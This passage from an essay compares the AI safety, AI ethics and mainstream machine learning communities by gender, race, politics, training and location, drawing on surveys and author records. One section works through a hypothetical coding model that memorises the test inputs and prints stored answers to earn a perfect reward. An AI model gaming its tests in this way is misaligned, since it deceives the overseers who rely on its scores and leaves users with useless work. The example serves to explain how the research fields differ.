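Recruitment can produce gaps of that size. Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, surveyed people who work in AI between November 2023 and March 2024, partly at NeurIPS. They advertised mainly through affinity groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI, which serve people from groups that are underrepresented in the field. Of the 796 people who completed the survey, 60.6% were women, nearly six times the share that Dreksler and colleagues found a few months later among authors at NeurIPS and similar conferences. This way of recruiting suited the survey's purpose,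 which was to compare how different groups experience their workplaces, and Abdulsalam and colleagues warn that women are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

By one estimate, women make up about 22% of the AI workforce. In LinkedIn data that WomenTech Network compiled, women were 26% of people newly hired into AI jobs in the United States in 2025 and 50% of other new hires. Both AI figures cover many jobs outside research, so neither is a good measure of women's share among people who write papers.

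Whether alignment research looks more male than mainstream machine learning depends on the comparison. Its share of women was similar to the 10% in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, but in 2024 it was below the roughly 20% that name-based estimates give for mainstream machine learning. The second comparison sets a survey against name-based estimates, and the two methods have different errors. If women were equally reluctant to answer both surveys, the true shares would both be higher but still about the same. Recent MATS figures also suggest that any gap is closing, because women made up 28% of successful applicants, compared with a name-based estimate of 21% for first authors at ICLR in 2024.

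News coverage is also a poor guide to the field's gender balance. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) analysed more than 78,000 American news articles about AI and found that headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women, while articles cited men as experts 4.3 times as often. Women therefore received about 6% of the mentions in headlines and 19% of the expert citations. The headline figure is lower than the share of women in any of these surveys.

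### AI ethics

No comparable survey gives the gender balance of AI ethics. The closest is *Four Years of FAccT*, for which Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) emailed 918 people who had written papers for FAccT, reviewed for it or helped to organise it between 2018 and 2021. Sixty answered, a response rate of 6.5%. The questionnaire did not ask about gender or race, but it did ask whether respondents belonged to "a marginalized/disadvantaged group or community". Of the 55 who answered that question, 23 (41.8%) said they did.

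Because so few people answered, the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 55%. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counts, so a yes could refer to gender, race, class, disability, sexuality or something else. The questionnaire invited criticism of the conference, so people who felt badly treated there may have been more eager to fill it in.

Michael and colleagues asked language researchers a similar question, and 26% said they belonged to an underrepresented minority in the field. Excluding those who preferred not to say, the figure is 29%, about 13 points below the FAccT figure. Chance alone could produce a gap that size between samples this small. The questions also mean different things. A white woman might well call herself underrepresented in language research but not disadvantaged, and a man from a poor family might do the reverse.

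The claim that AI ethics has more women therefore depends on the author records described earlier, where each comparison at least used the same method for both groups.

The table sets out what is available. Rows that share a method are safer to compare than rows that don't.

| Community | People covered | Women | Race or minority status | Source and year of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Alignment researchers | About 10% | No figure | Survey, Berg and colleagues, 2024 |
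| AI safety | Applicants who met MATS mentors' standard | 28% | No figure | Application records, MATS, 2026 |
| Mainstream machine learning | Authors at leading venues | 10.4% | No figure | Survey, Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 |
| Mainstream machine learning | Language researchers | 25% | 26% underrepresented minority | Survey, Michael and colleagues, 2022 |
| Mainstream machine learning | Authors at computer science conferences | About 21% | 37% white, 2.7% Black | Names, Acuna and Liang, 2018–2020 |
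| AI ethics | FAccT affiliates | No figure | 41.8% marginalised or disadvantaged | Survey, Laufer and colleagues, 2022 |
| AI ethics | Authors at FAccT and AIES | About 32% | 52% white, 3.4% Black | Names, Acuna and Liang, 2018–2020 |

AI ethics probably had a higher proportion of women than technical AI safety. Alignment research was about 10% women if the surveys were accurate, or about 20% if they missed half the women. Both figures are well below the estimate for authors at FAccT and AIES. The gap may be much smaller among people now entering AI safety, but there is no recent figure for newcomers to AI ethics to compare with the figures from MATS.

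### Race

There is no published figure for the racial make-up of AI safety researchers, so the fields cannot be compared on race. Berg and colleagues report their respondents' gender and age but not their race. MATS asks applicants about race but found the results hard to interpret because several groups are small and many answers are missing from one round.

The nearest substitute is the larger 2024 survey of EAs, in which 75% of respondents were white, 10.3% were Asian and 4.9% reported more than one racial identity. The white share has fallen from 88.5% in 2017, and it is lower among people who joined recently. The organisers warn that they can't tell how representative their respondents are, because nobody knows the true composition of the EA community.

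The 75% figure is not a reliable estimate for AI safety, even though EA supplied so many of the field's recruits. AE Studio surveyed EAs and alignment researchers in the same month, recruiting on the same forums, and found 2 men for every woman among the EAs and almost 9 among the alignment researchers. Since the gender ratios differ so much, there is little reason to trust the EA figure for race. Technical safety work also draws on computer science, which has many more Asian researchers than EA does, so the white share in AI safety could well be lower than 75%, though this is a guess that no survey has tested.

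The evidence for mainstream machine learning is slightly better, though it covers geography rather than race. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, about 49% of respondents were from Asia, 33% from Europe and 15% from North America, and only four of 538 were from Africa. If everyone from outside Asia and Africa were white, the white share would be about half. The true figure is probably lower, since many North Americans and Europeans in the field are not white, although a few respondents from Asia may describe themselves as white. Mainstream machine learning is therefore almost certainly less white than EA, but this is not evidence about AI safety.

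Abdulsalam and colleagues recorded race directly. Their 796 respondents included 314 who were white, 118 East Asian, 117 South Asian and 89 (11%) Black. The Black share is several times the 2.7% estimated from names for computer science conferences. But the organisations that distributed the survey included Black in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning group, so the figure reflects who received the survey as much as who works in the field.

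Adding a question about race to a survey like AE Studio's would have revealed little, because the sample was too small. If 3% of alignment researchers were Black, a random sample of 125 would contain about four Black people, but could easily contain anywhere from one to eight. Even a sample of 400 would give a range of about 1% to 5%, too wide to distinguish AI safety from either of the other communities on that measure. Fellowship application records are more promising, because they cover thousands of people and don't depend on volunteers. MATS and similar programmes could describe newcomers to AI safety fairly precisely by pooling several years of applications and publishing the counts by race, but the counts would not cover the older researchers who select and supervise those newcomers.

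## Surveys of members: political and moral views

Researchers have asked members of all three communities about their politics, though never with the same question. Most respondents in every survey placed themselves on the left, and very few people in AI ethics or AI safety called themselves conservative.

| Respondents | Number | On the left | On the right | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
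| FAccT affiliates, 2022 | 54 | 67% "liberal" | No "conservatives" | 33% wrote in a label, most often "socialist"; no "libertarians" |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | About 125 | About 55% "progressive" | 4 "conservatives" | Varied, with many written-in labels |
| EAs in AE Studio's survey, 2024 | About 250 | About 80% "progressive" | 2 "conservatives" | Varied, with many written-in labels |
| EAs in the larger survey, 2024 | Up to 2,078 | 70% | 4.5% | 11.9% centre, 7.3% libertarian |
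| Authors at leading machine learning venues, 2024 | 459 | 69.5% | 16.1% | 14.4% at the midpoint |

The first row comes from Laufer and colleagues and the last from Dreksler and colleagues. All five samples were voluntary, so the recruitment problems that affect their gender figures also affect these results.

### How far left, and compared with whom

Dreksler and colleagues asked machine learning authors and a sample of American adults to place themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). The machine learning authors averaged 3.6, and their most common answer was 3. The American adults averaged 4.6, with 44% below the midpoint and 37% above it.

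The researchers surveyed were mostly moderate. About 56% chose 2, 3 or 4, while 13% chose 0 or 1, compared with 20% of the American public. So machine learning researchers are more often on the left than the public, but less often on the far left.

At least 43 people finished the survey without answering this question, and right-wing researchers may have been more inclined to skip it. Even if all 43 were on the right, the share above the midpoint would rise only to about 23%. A bigger problem is that the authors came from all over the world, and "left" means different things in China, Germany and the United States, so the comparison with Americans is loose.

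The two surveys of EAs, both from 2024, suggest that method affects the results. One found that about 80% were on the left and fewer than 1% were conservative, while the other found 70% on the left and 4.5% on the right. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Recruitment may explain part of the difference, and wording probably explains some of the rest, because someone on the centre-right might accept "right-leaning" but not "conservative".

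For this reason, the 12-point gap between FAccT's 67% "liberal" and alignment researchers' 55% "progressive" means little by itself, and it is also within sampling error. But the 67% leaves out socialists, who had to write in their own label. If, hypothetically, 12 of the 18 FAccT respondents who wrote in a label were on the left, the FAccT total would be 89%, and the gap would be far too large to be due to chance. AI ethics is therefore probably further left than alignment research, though some of the alignment researchers who wrote in a label may also have been left-wing.

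### No conservatives in 54

It is tempting to conclude from the FAccT survey that the conference has no conservatives. But a small sample can easily miss a small group. If a share p of a community is conservative, the chance that a random sample of n people contains no conservatives is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a count of zero, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about −ln(0.05), which is very nearly 3. This gives

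p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. With 54 respondents, the limit is 3/54, or about 5.6%. (Without the approximation it is 5.4%.) So FAccT could be about one-twentieth conservative and still produce this result.

Four of the roughly 125 alignment researchers surveyed were conservative (3.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 8%). If the same share of FAccT affiliates were conservative, a random sample of 54 would contain none about one time in six. These surveys therefore can't show whether the share of conservatives differs between AI ethics and AI safety.

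The 16% of machine learning authors above the midpoint may not be a real contrast with either, because someone who chose 6 would not necessarily call themselves conservative. Only 2.6% chose 8, 9 or 10. If only they would call themselves conservative, mainstream machine learning would have about as few conservatives as alignment research.

The rule of three also assumes a random sample, but most of the people invited to the FAccT survey didn't answer it. Conservatives might have been more likely to ignore an invitation to discuss the values of a left-leaning conference, so their true share could exceed 5.6%. There is little reason to suspect that the organisers wanted this result. All five identify with liberal, progressive or left-wing values, but they began the study partly because they thought FAccT lacked political diversity.

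Dreksler and colleagues' method could settle some of this. Respondents could tick AI safety, AI ethics or fairness as areas of expertise, but the table of political views combines all respondents. Splitting it by expertise would allow all three communities to be compared on the same scale, although the ethics and safety groups might be very small.

### Socialists and libertarians

The communities differ more visibly in their non-conservative views. At FAccT, "socialist" was the most common alternative to "liberal", and nobody chose "libertarian". Among EAs, 7.3% were libertarian.

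This difference is probably not due to chance. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the libertarian share at FAccT at 5.6%, below the EA figure, and a random sample of 54 people from a community that is 7.3% libertarian would include no libertarians less than 2% of the time. But the 7.3% describes EAs, whose politics may differ from those of alignment researchers, as their gender balance does. The libertarian share of EAs has also fallen since the first surveys a decade ago, while the centre-left share has grown.

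In the FAccT survey, Laufer and colleagues also asked which values beyond fairness, accountability and transparency the conference should address, and the 36 replies suggest what kind of left-wing politics its members have in mind. Some respondents wanted more scrutiny of power and capitalism, and some wanted room for indigenous and other non-Western values. Respondents also mentioned solidarity, safety and harm prevention, which suggests that at least some people at FAccT saw safety as their concern too.

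Critics often call AI safety libertarian and also technocratic, meaning that it relies on experts to find technical solutions to political problems. None of these surveys measured whether members hold technocratic views.

Political labels are a poor guide to what people want done about AI. More than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which would probably require heavy government intervention. In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, about 66% of the American public agreed that governments should already be regulating AI systems that might have subjective experience. Only 41% of the machine learning researchers agreed, although they were further to the left than the public. The question concerned an unusual kind of AI system, so opinions on regulating ordinary products may be different.

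If politics contributes to the safety–ethics divide, it may be more because the two sides disagree about what the problem is than because they disagree about particular laws. One side might worry about corporate power, for example, and the other about a technology that nobody can control. A socialist and a libertarian could both support strict rules for AI companies and still distrust each other's reasons. This explanation is a guess, since no survey has asked members of either field how they see the other's politics.

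### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, holds that people's moral judgements rest on a few basic concerns. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, and sanctity (a concern with purity and the sacred). Earlier research found that liberal cultures tend to emphasise care and fairness.

AE Studio gave alignment researchers and EAs an updated questionnaire that reduces the theory to three dimensions: traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. EAs scored higher on compassion and alignment researchers scored higher on liberty, and both differences were statistically significant.

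The liberty result fits only loosely with the idea of a libertarian streak in AI safety. Liberty scores in both groups were spread around the middle of the scale, so being an alignment researcher is a poor predictor of how much someone values liberty. AE Studio also trained a model to predict respondents' opinions from their personality and moral scores, and the liberty score was the most useful input for predicting support for a pause. This doesn't show whether higher liberty scores went with more or less support, though one would expect people who value liberty to oppose a pause.

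Laufer and colleagues studied FAccT's moral outlook by analysing its papers rather than surveying its members. They used a dictionary that assigns words to the five original moral foundations and counted 48,473 matches in papers from 2018 to 2021.

| Foundation | Share of matches | Examples of frequent words |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 53.5% | fair, trust, bias, discrimination |
| Loyalty | 19.1% | group, community, company |
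| Authority | 18.8% | order, protect, rank, police |
| Care | 16.7% | health, help, harm, vulnerable |
| Sanctity | 3.8% | body, disease, mar |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some words belong to several foundations. "Protect", for instance, counts towards both care and authority.

Laufer and colleagues take these results as a sign that FAccT papers centre on care and fairness. They attribute the high counts for loyalty and authority mostly to words that fairness researchers need for their subject, rather than to patriotism or deference. For example, the two words in "protected group", a standard term for people covered by discrimination law, raise the counts for authority and loyalty. "Mar", a frequent match under sanctity, probably stands for March in lists of references.

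The same objection applies to the fairness count. Papers at a conference on fairness will contain the word "fair" whatever their authors' moral views, just as papers on cancer contain the word "disease". Without counts from other conferences, readers also can't tell whether 16.7% is a high figure for care.

The two sets of results can't be compared, because AE Studio's scores measure which moral statements people endorse, while the dictionary measures which words people use in their work. The dictionary also has no category for liberty, the dimension on which alignment researchers exceeded EAs. A fair comparison would require giving FAccT authors the questionnaire that alignment researchers answered. Running the dictionary on safety papers would be easier but much less informative, because it would mostly detect differences in subject matter.

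### Political donations

Donation records are a partial check on survey answers. American campaigns must report the names and employers of donors who give more than $200. These records reveal a good deal about staff at AI companies and safety organisations but less about AI ethics researchers, because many of them work at universities, and a university's name does not identify a person's field.

By the end of March 2026, Anthropic staff had made 302 campaign donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average donor gave over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI staff had made 162 donations worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors appeared to work on safety.

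Anthropic staff donated most to Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in San Francisco, two Democrats who led the passage of state AI safety laws. Staff at Redwood Research, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving also supported them. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main donor.

These donations fit the survey results, but they are weak evidence of left-wing views. Both candidates were running in heavily Democratic districts, where even a donor who cared only about AI regulation would have had to back a Democrat. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), donors said that party was not their main motive. They feared that industry money would frighten candidates out of criticising AI. One of them, an investor active in New York's EA community, had given to both parties. Safety groups and individual donors together had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races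 by October 2026.

Staff outside safety also donate to Democrats. Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations* covers Google employees in all kinds of jobs. Wiener and Bores again received the most, and about 7% of the money went to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator. The total covers only some races, so it doesn't show how Google's staff give overall.

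Much larger sums pass through political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections. Futurism, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that two PACs linked to Anthropic had spent $11 million on Democrats and $5.2 million on Republicans, while two linked to OpenAI had spent $14.1 million on Democrats and $8 million on Republicans. Democrats' share of the spending was 68% for the Anthropic-linked PACs and 64% for the OpenAI-linked PACs, although the two sides want opposite things from Congress. The party split in PAC spending mostly reflects strategy, since each side needs votes from both parties.

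The clearest political disagreement is inside OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $50 million to a pro-Trump PAC and to Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI regulation and spent millions against Bores. Pho and Waldron's analysis for the news site Mission Local, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (2026), found that the employees who gave most had backed Bores and groups supporting him. From January 2025 to June 2026, the period it covers, 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000 directly and 17 gave Wiener $93,000.

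Few people made these donations. Even at Anthropic, only 45 employees gave directly to Bores. At Google DeepMind, a single engineer gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 that staff contributed to federal races. The dollar totals therefore reflect the views of a few rich, motivated employees, and a survey that counted each person once could give quite a different picture of their colleagues.

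## What each community is trained to do

Computer science is the most common background in mainstream machine learning and AI ethics, and probably in AI safety too. The communities differ more in the other fields they draw on. Safety researchers have drawn on mathematics, physics and analytic philosophy, which works by precise definition and argument. Ethics researchers have drawn on law, social science, critical theory (the study of how power shapes ideas and institutions) and science and technology studies (STS), which examines how technology and society shape each other. Mainstream researchers mostly stay within computing and engineering.

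### Counting disciplines

Based on publication records, Acuna and Liang classify 88% of the people at large computer science conferences as working in computing or AI. Because the records cover publications rather than degrees, a physicist who switched to machine learning long ago would count as a computer scientist.

FAccT is more mixed, but still mostly technical. In Laufer and colleagues' survey, 75% of respondents reported expertise in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 39% in the humanities, social sciences or arts. Those percentages imply that 59 people answered and at least eight reported both. With so few answers, the true share with expertise in the humanities, social sciences or arts could easily be anywhere from 27% to 51%.

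Laufer and colleagues labelled the 224 papers that FAccT published from 2018 to 2021, often giving one paper several labels. They classed 61.3% as STEM, 29.7% as humanities, social science or arts, 11.3% as philosophy and 9.9% as law. They had no separate label for science and technology studies or critical theory. Fairness was a topic of 69% of the papers, and transparency and accountability were each a topic of 26%. Most fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between social groups, and few with fair procedures. Papers on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and had little on regulation.

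Laufer and colleagues also used a statistical model to group the papers by their vocabulary. Machine learning and quantitative work on fairness dominated throughout, though law, social science and ethics had grown by 2021. One survey respondent complained that philosophers were poorly integrated because the conference's work was so technical.

There is no similar count for AI safety, but philosophy seems to have mattered more in the field's early years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* sorts 323 recorded events, such as new organisations, papers and grants, by subject. The share of events in "Foundations and strategy", which includes philosophical work on global risks and mathematical theories of ideal agents, fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share in technical safety rose to about 60%. The first period has only nine events, and the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly,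 so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

Philosophers also took part in the wider discussion of AI's future. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 170 AI experts on that subject from 2012 and 2013, including 107 computer scientists, 20 philosophers and 10 mathematicians or physicists. They were not necessarily safety researchers, so the survey doesn't show that philosophers worked on AI safety.

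Fellowship programmes give some idea of who is entering safety now. MATS welcomes applicants from machine learning, mathematics, physics, economics, cognitive science, biology, public health and other fields, according to its *Policy and Governance* page. *Applying to MATS* says many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. Neither page gives numbers. The published figures, in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, group people by the research tracks they chose, which is only a rough guide to their degrees. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some are counted more than once. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers.

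| Track | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Offers | Share of all offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 76% | 107 | 85% |
| Theory | 687 | 31% | 36 | 29% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 20% | 17 | 13% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 17% | 20 | 16% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 13% | 6 | 5% |

Selection for the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on AI models, favoured technical training. MATS used the formula

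score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S,

where R is research skill, T is technical skill and S is soft skills. Machine learning engineering made up half of T, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also multiplied R by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant.

An applicant with 80 out of 100 on everything and directly relevant experience would score 80. With distant experience, the same applicant would score 0.50 × 0.60 × 80 + 28 + 12 = 64. A sociologist who could code as well as the other applicants might therefore score 16 points lower.

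MATS trains people to run experiments, so it has good reason to want engineers, but its coding test may not have helped much in selecting fellows. Scores on the test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows (MATS, 2026). Mentors rated only the people who were admitted, most of whom had probably done well on the test, and that alone would weaken the correlation. MATS still recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. In the 2024 survey of alignment researchers, more than 55% agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary.

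### A hiring model that rejects qualified women

People with different training can diagnose the same failure differently. Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions, and the model rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men.

A safety researcher would probably look first at the training objective. The company wanted to find good workers, but it trained the model to predict whom its managers would have hired. If those managers accepted 60% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women, even a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would reproduce the gap. The remedy would be to train the model on a better target, such as later job performance, and to check what it had learned.

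A lawyer or sociologist would ask why the company's managers turned women away, who decided to automate the process, and whether rejected applicants could learn the reason and appeal. Changing the model's target to job performance might not help if the same managers wrote the performance reviews. The lawyer or sociologist might propose legal liability, outside audits, or not using the model at all.

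A computer scientist who works on fairness would be more likely to turn the complaint into an equation:

P(accepted | qualified woman) = P(accepted | qualified man).

Here the two sides are 40% and 60%, and the task is to adjust the model until they match.

A mainstream machine learning researcher might suspect a distribution shift, meaning that the model is being used on data that differ from its training data. If few women applied in the past, the model had few examples of women to learn from and may make more mistakes about them now. The usual remedies are to collect more data on women or give the existing data on them more weight.

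All of these diagnoses could be partly right, but they lead to different predictions. If the problem is a shortage of examples, adding more past decisions about women should shrink the gap. If the managers were biased, more of their decisions will only teach the model their bias more accurately. Switching to performance reviews would then fix the problem only if the reviews were fair. To check whether they were, the company would need evidence from outside its hiring data, such as interviews with staff. Social scientists know how to collect such evidence, but many engineers don't.

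The example is invented, but the vocabulary of real papers fits it fairly well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that words such as "disparity", "injustice" and "recourse" were distinctive of ethics papers, while safety papers more often discussed technical bugs, unfamiliar inputs and attacks on models. But no diagnosis is exclusive to one community. Roytburg and Miller note that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included robustness to distribution shift among its five problems. Ethics researchers study how such shifts affect fairness.

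### A model that games its reward

A safety researcher would be more likely to pick reward hacking as an example. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs and rewards it for the share of tests each program passes. One program attempts the task, passes seven of ten tests and earns 0.7. Another recognises the ten test inputs and prints stored answers, which earns 1.0 although the program is useless on any other input. Training reinforces whatever earns more, so the model learns to write programs like the second.

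A safety researcher sees this small failure as a warning about larger ones. A more capable model might find loopholes that its overseers can't detect, so fixing this set of tests is not enough. Safety researchers therefore work on scalable oversight, monitoring a model's reasoning, and interpretability.

A mainstream researcher might call the same behaviour a flaw in the metric. They would add hidden tests, vary the inputs and check whether performance improved. Safety researchers would do that too, so the two groups mainly disagree about whether the failure is evidence of how future systems will behave.

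An ethics researcher might ask who chose the tests and who would be harmed by the mistake. If a government used one of these programs to calculate welfare payments, people who had no say in the tests could lose money while the company advertised a perfect score. A sociologist might compare this to a school that teaches to the test, where much of the blame lies with whoever set the target. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study unreliable benchmarks, but ethics papers focus on fair outcomes and safety papers on misuse, poor robustness and uncontrolled capabilities.

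Each field's usual tools work less well on the other's example. A rejected job applicant would still have no way to appeal if the model were trained on a better objective. Giving people a right of appeal won't expose a model that cheats in ways its users can't see.

### Evidence and where it is published

Early safety researchers relied on philosophical argument and mathematics because the systems they feared did not yet exist. Their successors can test real models, so they work more like other machine learning researchers. Ethics researchers also run experiments, but many use interviews, fieldwork, legal analysis and accounts from people who have been harmed.

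Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers in safety and ethics tended to value research with human participants less than their colleagues did, and collaborated less across disciplines. Researchers of all kinds agreed that the field needs more evidence about AI's effects on people. In follow-up interviews, several technical researchers criticised attempts to reduce harm to a single number. But the 17 interviewees had volunteered, and most had some experience related to human research, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than their colleagues.

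Training only partly explains why such studies are rare. Respondents' main obstacles were a lack of time, money and access to participants, and some described tension with their mentors or institutions.

Bo and colleagues warn that safety and ethics could repeat a mistake made in explainable AI, which develops ways to explain models' decisions. Researchers in that field built technical tools assuming that explanations would help people work with AI, but later experiments found that explanations could lead people to rely on it too much and make worse decisions.

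Numbers also carry more authority than testimony within AI ethics. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, most of whom worked at companies. Quantified practices such as model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's performance and limits, gained some legitimacy, but colleagues often dismissed concerns that drew on personal experience. So the disagreement about evidence is partly among ethics researchers, as well as between them and safety researchers.

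Researchers' publishing habits also reflect their training. Computer scientists mostly write short, peer-reviewed conference papers, while legal scholars, philosophers and social scientists also write long articles and books. Safety researchers publish conference papers, preprints and forum posts, and books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* have been influential in the field.

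These habits make work harder for outsiders to find and judge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left blog posts out of their collection because the posts usually lack the standard publication data they needed. Someone who relied on their 1,780 safety papers would miss many of the field's debates. An ethics researcher who found a forum post might not know whether any expert had checked it.

Peer review across disciplines has its own problems. FAccT respondents rated the conference 3.95 out of 5 for exposing members to other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how its mix of reviewers had affected review quality. Respondents commonly suggested separating papers and reviewers by expertise, which might improve the reviews but would also reduce the mixing of disciplines.

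### Separating training from gender

Women are more common in some of the disciplines that feed AI ethics, so an apparent effect of gender may be an effect of training. For example, male applicants to MATS leaned towards mechanistic interpretability and female applicants towards governance. MATS suggested that this might reflect the fields they came from, because men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, and women about 60% in the humanities.

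Differences in training could produce a gender gap in who chooses governance, even if gender itself had no effect. Suppose 20% of applicants with technical degrees and 60% of other applicants choose governance, regardless of gender. If 80% of the men and 50% of the women have technical degrees, then 28% of the men and 40% of the women will choose governance. The real applicants may not fit this explanation so neatly, because women also leaned towards cooperative AI, a partly technical area that studies how AI systems can cooperate with people and each other.

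Comparing men and women in the same field gives a better test. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 people who had written preprints in four AI-related areas of computer science. When asked for their greatest worry about AI, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias. The gap is too large to be chance, and it suggests that gender matters even among people who publish in the same areas. But the sample included some social scientists who study AI, and if they made up a larger share of the women than of the men, training could explain part of the gap. The result is also uncertain because only about 5% of those invited completed the survey.

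Women in the 2024 alignment survey were also more likely than men to want the field to be multidisciplinary, and slightly less likely to think the work requires a technical degree. This evidence is weaker because the survey included only about a dozen women.

Work assignments can produce a gender gap among people with the same training. One of Widder's interviewees, a machine learning engineer with a master's degree, was the only woman on her team. After she completed the steps for releasing a product once, which can include ethics questionnaires, her colleagues left the job to her every time. A count of people who do ethics work would include her whether or not the work interested her.

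More than 90% of both men and women in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named something other than bias, so the gender gap, whatever its cause, is small compared with what they had in common. Women were only 18% of respondents, so roughly two-thirds of the people most worried about bias were men. If women's share doubled to 36% and the additional women held the same views, the proportion naming bias would rise only from about 4.7% to 5.4%.

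## Where the three communities are located

The largest hub for AI safety is the San Francisco Bay Area, and the second largest is London. AI ethics researchers are more spread out, but most work in North America and Europe. In mainstream machine learning, more leading authors now work in China than in the United States.

### AI safety: the Bay Area and London

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* doesn't give locations, but most of the technical organisations it lists have a well-known main office. If all of an organisation's staff are counted at that office, roughly 45% of the technical staff are in the Bay Area and 20% are in London. London's share depends heavily on two employers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with 50 people and Google DeepMind with 30. These percentages are rough because some of DeepMind's safety staff work in California and several smaller teams work remotely.

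Job advertisements were similarly concentrated. *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF*, a LessWrong discussion from before June 2024, counted 112 safety and policy jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board, of which 61 (54%) were in San Francisco and 16 (14%) in London. Even AISI, a British government body, has opened an office in San Francisco, and its *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives access to talent as one reason.

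Counting organisations instead of staff gives a similar American share. Failure First's directory, *AI Safety Organisations*, lists 117 organisations in 16 countries. Of its first 106 entries, 48 are in the US, 13 are in the UK, and none is in China, Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The directory is less reliable than the staff count because it lists some organisations twice and includes general bodies such as the OECD.

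Staff counts also include some people more than once. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes*, by a contractor who mapped the field for MATS in spring 2026, describes a man who held senior positions at four organisations. He had funded many safety groups, and some had given him a leadership or advisory role. This double counting probably inflates the counts for hubs most, since funders and advisers tend to live there.

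AI safety recruits from a group that is much more spread out than its jobs. In the larger 2024 survey of EAs, 34% of respondents lived in the US, 13.5% in the UK and 32% elsewhere in Europe. Only 5.7% lived in the Bay Area and 6.7% in London. Someone in Warsaw can read the forums and take an online course, but will often have to move for a job. This favours people who can afford to move and can get a visa.

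### AI ethics: institutions and conferences

There seems to be no comparable staff count for AI ethics. Its best-known independent institutes include AI Now and Data & Society in New York and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, but many of its researchers work at universities, so author records are a better guide. Shrestha and colleagues found that American authors led more than half of the papers in general fairness research.

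FAccT has tried to reach beyond this base by changing location. It met in New York, Atlanta and Barcelona in its first three years, online in 2021, in Seoul in 2022, in Chicago in 2023 and in Rio de Janeiro in 2024. It has since met in Athens and Montreal. AIES stayed in North America and Europe, apart from one year in Honolulu and one online.

Holding FAccT in Rio makes it cheaper for a student in São Paulo to attend, but it may not change who writes the papers, because authors have to do the research months earlier with whatever money and supervision they have at home. No one appears to have compared FAccT's authors before and after the Seoul and Rio meetings.

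Mainstream machine learning conferences also meet in poorer countries, so doing so doesn't distinguish AI ethics from the mainstream. ICLR met in Kigali in 2023 and Rio in 2026, and NeurIPS 2025 took place mainly in San Diego, with satellite meetings in Mexico City and Copenhagen.

### Whom FAccT papers study

A study's participants may live in a different country from its authors. Psychologists call samples WEIRD if they come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. People from these societies make up most research participants but only a small minority of the world's population. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined how far FAccT relied on such samples.

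"WEIRD FAccTs" reviewed all 416 papers published at the AI ethics conference FAccT from 2018 to 2022 and found that 226 used a dataset. It excluded papers whose data did not describe people, or did not give the number of people or their country, which left 128. Of these, 84% relied only on participants from Western countries, and 63% relied only on Americans. That 63% is some 15 times the US share of the world's population, which is about 4%.

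Septiandri and colleagues also report that 93.6% of all participants were American, but this figure is less informative because repeated counting lets a few large American surveys dominate the total. They counted a dataset's participants again each time a paper used it, to show the influence of popular datasets. A German credit dataset of 1,000 people that appeared in 13 papers therefore added 13,000 participants.

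The 84% describes the people studied, so it is not an estimate of how many FAccT authors are Western. If a researcher in Lagos tested an algorithm on American court records, the paper would count as Western. Still, where researchers work and whom they study are probably related, because researchers often study people nearby. At CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, 81% of papers studied people from the country where the authors worked.

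CHI was also somewhat less Western than FAccT, with 73% of its papers using Western samples. Septiandri and colleagues found no evidence that the authors' countries, the sample sizes or the use of ready-made datasets explained the difference. Ready-made datasets still matter within FAccT, where the only papers that added much variety were those whose authors had collected their own data through interviews or surveys.

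The result covers only 31% of FAccT's papers, and none after 2022. The papers that didn't name a country may well have been even more American, since authors are more likely to name the country when it isn't the one readers would assume.

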